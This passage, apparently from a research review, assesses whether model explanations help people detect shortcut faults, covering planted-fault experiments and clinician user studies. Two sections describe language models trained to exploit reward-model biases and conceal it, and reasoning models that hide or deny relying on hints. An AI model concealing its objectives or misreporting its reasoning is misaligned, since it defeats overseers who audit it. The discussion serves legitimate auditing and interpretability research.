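Explanations first revealed the fault in about half of these cases, which shows that they can find faults. The cases don't show that explanations find more faults than other methods, because most of the researchers were developing or promoting explanation methods and naturally used them. Only one product here is known to have been in routine use at hundreds of hospitals, and outside data exposed its fault.

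The methods also gave different information. In the X-ray cases, outside data showed how much performance the networks lost, but finding out why took further work. The heat maps of the horse photos immediately showed the likely cause, but not how often the model would fail. Reading the list of inputs takes less work than either method, and every buyer should do it, but it works only when each input means something on its own, so it would not help with a network whose inputs are 50,000 pixels.

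In most of the cases, the convincing evidence came from changing the cue and seeing whether the output changed, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. Without such a test, a developer could remove only the most visible cue, such as the metal tokens, and leave the others in place.

Published cases can't show how common these faults are, because a striking failure is likely to get more attention than a report that a network's heat maps looked sensible. Lapuschkin and colleagues came closest to a proper survey. They examined all 20 categories for both of their models and found clear problems in only a few. But they used one old collection of photos, so their results are weak evidence about the products that companies sell today.

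There is also no count of the faults that explanations missed. Careful people overlooked the aeroplane borders when they examined the heat maps by hand, and the chest pain pattern in the pneumonia data went unnoticed for about twenty years. These misses are known only because someone later found the faults another way. To measure how often an explanation method misses a fault, researchers need models with planted faults.

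## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

When experimenters put a fault into a network themselves, they know what a correct explanation should show. The usual design is:

1. Choose a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's initials on an X-ray.
2. Add the cue to the training examples of one class and train a network on them. Train a second network on clean examples.
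3. Add the cue to new examples and check that it changes the first network's answers but not the second's.
4. Apply the explanation method to both networks.
5. Count the hits (the explanation shows the cue in the faulty network), the misses (it doesn't) and the false alarms (it shows the cue in the clean network).

The verification claim is that explanations help people tell sound networks from faulty ones, so testing it takes all three counts. Case reports mostly supply hits. A method that highlighted the corner of every picture would have looked excellent on the horse photos, but a planted-fault experiment would reveal the problem because the method would highlight the corner for the clean network too.

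### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then gave the network skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It sorted 97% of these into the class that went with the background, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

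The researchers made heat maps with 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. They compared each map with an ideal one that put all the weight on the background and none on the animal. They measured the match with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

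On a looser standard, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. This standard weighted the ideal map by each method's own heat map for the empty background, so the score partly reflected the method's consistency with itself. VarGrad, one of the two methods that had failed the strict comparison, scored highest, at 0.98. The strict scores are better evidence, and they show that most of the methods can reveal a shortcut that fills the whole background.

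The methods did much worse with other faults. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, then compared the heat maps for these images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a developer looking for mislabelled images would have seen little difference.

Researchers replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting from the top layer. The heat maps from several explanation methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), hardly changed when the upper layers became random. The network's decisions depended on those layers, so the maps can't have faithfully shown how the network made them.

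Judging heat maps by eye can also mislead. For pictures of clothes, maps made from the plain gradient of the output looked similar whether the network was trained on clothes or on handwritten digits (a structural similarity, SSIM, of 0.70). But the pixel rankings in the two maps were almost uncorrelated.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most of those who saw heat maps from the network with the background shortcut noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some would still have sold the network.

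### A cue that nobody mentioned

The researchers who compared those heat maps with the ideal knew that the background was the problem, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help in that situation.

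They used three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of hands, assessing X-rays of knees, and identifying dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. To check that a network relied on a cue, they calculated

*S* = *P*(*f*(*x* + cue) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*)

where *c* is the class they had paired with the cue. *S* is the share of other images that the network moves into class *c* once the cue is added. They called a network faulty if *S* was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

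The table shows how closely each method's heat maps for tagged images matched a map that highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the slope of the output over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Knees, faulty | Knees, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
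| Plain slope | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag in the "faulty" columns, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly in the "normal" columns, even though normal networks ignored the tag. For dog breeds, the plain slope highlighted it slightly more in the normal network than in the faulty one. A developer who sees a tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably revealed it.

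To imitate a developer who has never seen the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heat maps for untagged images. If the maps were alike, they wouldn't alert the developer. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The paper's rule of thumb counts those lower values as weak similarity, so those maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. This is reasonable, because a developer rarely has a normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag.

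Some real faults are easier to find than this comparison suggests, though. About a fifth of the horse photos that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied had the copyright tag, so anyone who looked through enough heat maps would have come across it.

The researchers also tried TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user names. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the list of concepts, and it did not falsely flag normal networks. It had trouble detecting the blur. When the planted cue was not on the list, the scores for the other concepts did not reveal the fault. Ranking the training images by their influence on a decision had a similar limit, because someone had to start from an image that contained the cue.

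Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues. Without the warning, none of the explanation methods led people to clearly reject the faulty networks. With it, only TCAV did, with a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation.

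These results support using some explanations to confirm a suspicion that a network relies on a particular cue, but testing the cue directly is better because it raises no false alarm when the network ignores the cue. Explanations were least useful for discovering cues nobody suspected, which is the task developers most need them for.

Some newer methods also require the user to suspect a specific fault beforehand. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare a network's heat maps with those of a second network trained to recognise a particular attribute. This can show where in the image the attribute matters, but someone has to choose the attribute first.

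### Information that people cannot see

A heat map might contain signs of a fault that people miss. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human judge with a neural network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks from different starting weights, mostly on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the judge network to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

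On one set of shapes, the judge was right for 80% of heat maps when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe, and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture. Guessing would give 50%. With lists of influential training images instead of heat maps, it was right 80% to 89% of the time. It also did well on heat maps for pictures without the cue, as long as they came from the class that had carried the cue in training. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about shortcuts, often in a form people can't see.

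This result is good evidence against the claim that the explanations contain no information, but it doesn't solve the developer's problem. The judge had studied explanations from 70 networks with the same cue it was looking for, and a developer facing an unknown cue has no such examples.

A judge with 80% accuracy would also raise many false alarms if faults are uncommon. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 networks are faulty, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the faulty networks and 80% of the sound ones. It would catch 8 of the faulty networks and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 sound ones, so 18 of its 26 alarms would be false.

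### Looking at the training images

A heat map of a test image cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a network that tells sheep from cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training photos of sheep and left the test photos unchanged. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such mistake, a standard heat map highlighted the sheep, so a developer would have learned nothing about the square from it.

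Their method makes a heat map of a training image instead. For a test image *j* and a training image *i*, it first calculates

*S* = cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ)

where *g* lists how the network's error on an image would change with each weight. If *S* is high, a training step that reduces the error on image *i* should also reduce the error on image *j*. The method then works out how *S* would change with each pixel of the training image, and draws the result as a heat map. For the mistaken sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

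To test the maps more generally, Bacha and George trained a network for one more step on only the 20% of pixels that the method ranked highest in a training image. On average, the error on the matching test image fell by 0.08, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they used a random 20% of the pixels. So the maps pick out pixels that matter to training. The evidence that they reveal shortcuts is weaker, since it comes mainly from one conspicuous square. The method also needs the training data, which a customer usually doesn't have.

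### Shortcuts in sound recordings

A more realistic experiment used sounds that occur together in real life. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they chose an accompanying sound, such as laughter for applause. One network learned applause from clips that also contained laughter, and another learned it from clips without laughter.

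They checked which shortcuts the networks had learned by testing them with and without the accompanying sound. They then looked for explanations as follows:

1. Silence different parts of a clip and record how the network's output changes.
2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models, which can describe recordings in words, say what they hear.
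4. Have a language model find descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and keep those on which at least three of the six models agree.

| Sound to recognise | Accompanying sound | Balanced accuracy with it | Without it | Recurring descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
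| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The networks learned four of the five shortcuts. The descriptions clearly identified three of them, but the fourth, wind, appeared only as "continuous sound", which would help only someone who went back and listened to the clips. One of the six audio models identified all four shortcuts by itself, but nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

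The method never named the accompanying sound for a network trained without it, so by that measure it raised no false alarms. But it gave some odd descriptions. For the clean applause network, it listed "explosion", which misdescribed clapping, and "beep", which probably came from music that the silencing had cut short. An auditor who didn't know the right answer would have had to investigate both.

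This is the most encouraging result for discovery, because nobody specified what the method should look for. But it is based on five pairs of sounds, and the reported results use one of twelve settings the researchers tried.

### Testing text cues by editing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts without using explanations of the network. It studies BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The cues behind these shortcuts occurred naturally in the data and were not planted, but earlier research had established many of them, so the results could be partly checked.

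A newer language model reads samples of the training data, without the labels, and proposes patterns that seem irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and they measure

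Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

If the probability of the label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points, they conclude that the network used the cue.

BERT used nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa used six. The only cue that neither network used was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, which made the odds of a contradiction about ten times as high. An auditor who examined only the data would have reported a fault that neither network had.

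As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on reviews, where words like "horrible" are proper evidence. They tested 13 words or patterns that strongly predicted the label and found that BERT did not depend on any particular one. In a check of the main experiment's edits, the label was still correct for 94 of 100 edited texts.

The method only covers patterns that someone can write as a true-or-false test, which excludes things like tone. It also removes several cues together when they occur in the same text, so it can overstate the effect of each. Still, it discovered cues and confirmed that the networks used them, which weakens the claim that only an explanation can discover such cues.

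### Finding and repairing faults with little data

Many companies and hospitals have only a small dataset, with few examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Delzer and Bender (2026) recreated this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of these had only 1,000 images for training and for validation, which developers use to choose settings. Each unusual combination, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark when most smiling faces had a bold one, had eight examples for training and two for validation.

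In one version, the task was to find cancer in tissue images that differed in colour between two hospitals. The network scored 99% on the validation data, but 55% on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis, and only 9% on the worst combination.

Delzer and Bender then tried to find the shortcuts by sorting heat maps into groups, the procedure that had revealed the aeroplane borders. They couldn't get usable groups in four of the nine versions, including both versions of a task in which the network had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have repeated them.

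Attempts at repair were more successful. The best method overall was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher checks each image. If only the shortcut has changed, the image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD gave the highest average accuracy across the groups in six of the nine versions. For smiling faces with watermarks, it raised the average from 51% to 80%. In one version of the tissue task, the average didn't change, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

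There are two reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. Bender helped invent the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a developer with scarce data wouldn't have such a network, and a human expert would have to check the images instead.

The shortage of validation data affected every method that needed to know which images contained the cue. With two examples in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer has almost no basis for choosing between two repairs. Even after an explanation finds a shortcut, someone still needs to collect or make examples in which the shortcut fails.

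### A hidden objective in a language model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted a more complicated fault in a language model. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit such biases and to conceal this.

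Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to find relevant internal features, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden objective can be found, but not that the teams needed an explanation of the model's internals to find it. Only one team had an outsider's level of access, so its failure is weak evidence that outsiders can't succeed.

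AuditBench, a much larger follow-up from 2026, consists of 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to users. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An automated investigator tried to identify them using different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model. Some tools that performed well when tested alone didn't help the investigator.

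The first experiment suggests that access to a model's internals matters a great deal, while the second suggests that good questioning can uncover many of the faults. AuditBench includes far more models, but its investigator was a program, and people might make better use of internal features.

### Hints in the question

Planted cues can also test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

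The researchers also trained models in settings where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training program rewarded that answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time. In most of the settings, they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of their written reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning to check what these models had learned would almost always have missed the fault.

A model might leave the hint out for brevity. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in late 2025 that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false, and found that models mentioned hints much more often when they could write more. But in 2026 William Walden reported that reasoning models would deny relying on a hint even when he asked them directly and had allowed them to use it. A denial is worse than an omission because it could persuade a user to stop looking for what influenced the answer.

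Even an innocent omission is a serious problem for verification, because the user needs the missing information. The tests cast less doubt on other uses. A written argument can still help a user check whether an answer is right, and a hard problem may require a model to write down steps that it could skip in a multiple-choice question.

### Whether planted faults are too easy

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. A planted cue is usually a single, conspicuous object that almost always accompanies one class, and experimenters keep only the networks that rely on it heavily. The X-ray networks, by contrast, could recognise the hospital from most parts of the image, so a heat map had no single spot to highlight. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current tests may not carry over to real situations.

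This objection weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. A method that finds a red square may still miss a slight difference in colour between two scanners, but one that misses a blurred background, or highlights a tag the network ignores, is unlikely to become more reliable when the cue is subtler. However, tests with planted faults can be unfairly hard in other ways. The people in the 2022 experiment judged a model they had never seen before, whereas a radiologist who works with a system for months may learn to recognise its odd behaviour.

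Experiments with natural cues partly answer the objection. The sounds in the audio study occurred together in real recordings. One of Delzer and Bender's datasets contained a natural shortcut, and a network trained on it judged the maturity of ovarian follicles partly by their size. The network was right 84.5% of the time overall but only 48% on the worst group. In these cases, researchers had to confirm the shortcut by testing, and they could have missed others in the same data.

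Planted-fault experiments can't show how often commercial models have faults, because the experimenters decide how many to plant. A company therefore can't use these studies to work out how likely its own model is to be sound after passing a heat-map inspection. It could better estimate how well its own reviewers detect faults by planting several faults in copies of the model, mixing these with sound copies, and recording which ones the reviewers reject.

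## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a model

An explanation that reveals a fault is useful only if the people who see it draw the right conclusion. To test this, researchers usually give people a model's answers as advice on a series of cases, such as scans, and record what they decide with and without explanations. Most of these experiments measure whether people know when to follow a particular answer. The verification claim also covers the broader judgement of whether to use the model at all, which fewer experiments test.

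### The comparison that matters

An explanation normally comes with a prediction, and the prediction alone may account for most of the benefit. The effect of the explanation is therefore the difference between advice with it and the same advice without it. In one experiment, a team that included Guo and Hamarneh asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map came with the prediction. A company could truthfully advertise that explainable AI had raised the surgeons' accuracy by 6 points, even though 5.2 of those points came from the prediction and the other 0.8 was not statistically significant.

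The team had chosen its heat map method from 16 candidates for how accurately it described the model, so a careless choice of method probably isn't to blame. The model was right 88.0% of the time, and the surgeons could do much better than that only by catching its mistakes.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether people catch mistakes. If the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, then

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

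where *a* is how often people decide correctly after right advice and *b* is how often they do so after wrong advice. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and doctors who see its bare advice have *a* = 80% and *b* = 60%. Their accuracy is 78%. Now suppose an explanation is so persuasive that they follow everything, which makes *a* 100% and *b* zero. Their accuracy rises to 90%, but they no longer catch any of the model's mistakes.

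Experimenters therefore need to include wrong advice and report the results for right and wrong advice separately, but some don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that used only cases with correct advice, so it couldn't show whether the explanations would also have led people to follow wrong advice.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

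*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and distinguishes trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, which researchers often confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how often people follow the advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. For example, a nurse may have to use a system she distrusts because her hospital requires it, and a doctor may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with him.

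The most informative cases are those in which a person answers first, then sees advice that differs from their answer:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct use of advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

An explanation that helps people judge a model's advice should reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance, while one that only makes them more compliant will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. When the person and the model agree from the start, the final answer is weaker evidence of how much the person relied on the model, because they may have ignored its advice.

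Of the 22 experiments, 20 also collected subjective ratings, such as trust or confidence. These ratings can help a company learn whether customers will like its product, but they are poor evidence that customers can tell when the product is wrong.

### Recognising a bad model

In 2016, the inventors of the LIME explanation method tested whether people could recognise a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it labelled almost any animal on snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow.

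| | Predictions only | After LIME explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the design was weak. The same students answered the same questions twice, and no control group answered them twice without seeing explanations. The experiment also didn't include a sound model, so a student who distrusted every model would have got a perfect score. Of the 27 students, 17 already did not trust the classifier after seeing only its predictions.

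The same researchers ran another experiment that tests the verification claim more directly, because the worse model had the higher test accuracy. They trained two classifiers to sort online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One used giveaways such as author names and scored 94.0% on its test data, but only 57.3% on websites from elsewhere. The researchers removed many of these giveaways by hand for the other classifier, which scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the websites. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, compared explanations of the two side by side and usually chose the classifier that did better on the websites. However, neither classifier was a deep network, and comparing two models is easier than judging one.

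Later experiments were less encouraging. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that a deep network had mislabelled a photo and asked them to guess, from five options, which wrong label it had given. If heat maps help people understand a network, they should make this task easier. Workers who saw heat maps guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw only the photo. In a stricter repeat with separate groups, the figures were 63% and 73%.

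Some of the network's mistakes seemed to come from shortcuts. For example, it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the photo showed no curtain. In the repeat experiment, heat maps lowered the workers' accuracy on such photos from 59% to 41%, even though heat maps ought to be especially useful for this kind of mistake. There were only 18 of these photos, and the workers saw five heat maps at once, which may have confused them.

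*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of whether explanations protect professionals from a biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states to see AI advice with or without heat maps. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw some predictions from standard models and some from deliberately biased ones. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

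| | Advice only | Advice with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most of the harm still remained. The small improvement from heat maps was not statistically significant, although the experiment could not rule out a benefit of several points.

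The clinicians had enough information to suspect a fault, but apparently didn't recognize it as a sign of one. People who rated dog-breed classifiers with planted faults behaved similarly when nobody had warned them about false cues. Participants in the husky experiment may have done better because they had studied how models fail and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier made its decisions.

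### Specialists with and without explanations

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 close-up images of skin, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first diagnosed the images after seeing a model's diagnosis. Later, they diagnosed the same images again, and the model also named a visible characteristic that dermatologists use in diagnosis and highlighted where it was. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase.

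With eight images of each kind, each image counts for 6.25 points of balanced accuracy, so the average gain was less than half an image per dermatologist. Balanced accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The explanations always came second, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are bad at remembering medical images they have seen before. That makes the dermatologists less likely to have recalled particular moles, but they could still have got better at the task or paid more attention the second time. Showing half of them the explanations first would have controlled for this.

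Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning 31 medical geneticists to separate groups. They asked the geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photos of faces, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw heat maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The researchers chose the photos so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

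| Change after seeing the model's output | Prediction only | Prediction with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | +19 points | +15 points |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | −21 points | −21 points |
| Confidence when the model was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the model was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The heat maps did not protect the geneticists from wrong predictions. The geneticists' confidence, rated on a five-point scale, seemed to match the model's correctness slightly more closely with heat maps. This could be useful if an unsure geneticist ordered another test, but the groups were small and the experiment did not offer that option.

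Heat maps were more successful in two experiments that Julian Senoner and colleagues published in 2024. Workers in an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. In both experiments, some participants saw only the model's prediction and others also saw a heat map. The heat maps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists, and both gains were significant. These experiments are some of the strongest evidence that explanations can help specialists, because they tested specialists on their own kind of work and compared explanations with predictions alone.

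### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models can give reasons in words, which may be easier to judge than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

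| | Short answer | Step-by-step reasons | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model's main diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |
| How often they followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons did 7.2 points better than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

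However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. A radiologist who copied every answer would have scored 5 percentage points higher with the step-by-step version without reading the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether each of the model's diagnoses and explanations was correct. The radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer, a significant difference. The second check used only the cases where the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct in every version or incorrect in every version. In these cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasons and 89.6% with the short answer, which was not a significant difference.

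The checks don't settle whether the reasons had a real effect. The regression supports one, but it depends on assumptions about how the radiologists' accuracy varied between cases. The matched comparison is easier to interpret, but it uses less data and, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, excludes the cases where the form of the output made the most difference. It also provides little evidence about GPT-4's mistakes, since accuracy near 90% suggests that GPT-4 was right in most of the remaining cases.

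Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify and correct a model's errors. This is fair when reasons are compared with the list of five, which led radiologists to accept most of the wrong diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with reasons and with the short answer, so the conclusion doesn't hold for that comparison. The advantage of reasons over the short answer appeared when the model was right. Radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the stated reasons were wrong (94% compared with 91%). This suggests that they weren't checking the reasons, but the evidence is weak because the two figures come from different cases.

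### Lay people

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and showed each of them 20 predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants judged whether a person in old US census data earned above a certain amount, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

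Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw none, but much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance to analyze correct and wrong predictions separately, so this finding needs to be replicated. But it explains how people could follow a mostly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate.

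People who saw very persuasive explanations took longer to decide and followed the model somewhat less than those who saw neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and accuracy in the same people. They gave 27 participants visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step.

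| | Alone | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the model's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. A follow-up that split 100 people into separate groups also found no significant gain from written explanations, heat maps or the model's stated probabilities.

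The result was very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each and chose the questions so that the model was right on six.

| Shown with the model's answer | Chose the answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
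| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations improved both columns that matter, so people weren't simply more compliant. People who saw them also scored higher than the 60% the model would have scored alone. This is the clearest case in this section of explanations improving appropriate reliance. But it is only one experiment, with 20 people in each group, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

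### When the explanation is wrong

People could also do better with explanations just because the extra text makes them slow down or feel reassured. Researchers can test this by keeping the advice the same and replacing the explanation with nonsense.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested whether explanations help clinicians judge a deep network that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart, and the researchers measured how far these doses were from an expert panel's.

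| | No AI | Dose only | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation had no significant further effect on the error. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons, so that a patient's age might be given the influence that belonged to blood sugar. They kept the recommended doses the same and did not tell the clinicians about the change. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians.

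So the clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. It is less clear whether they reacted badly. The benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, and a clinician who uses explanations to verify a model should lose confidence in it when the reasons are absurd. In this experiment the loss of confidence was misplaced, because the dose came from the same network as before.

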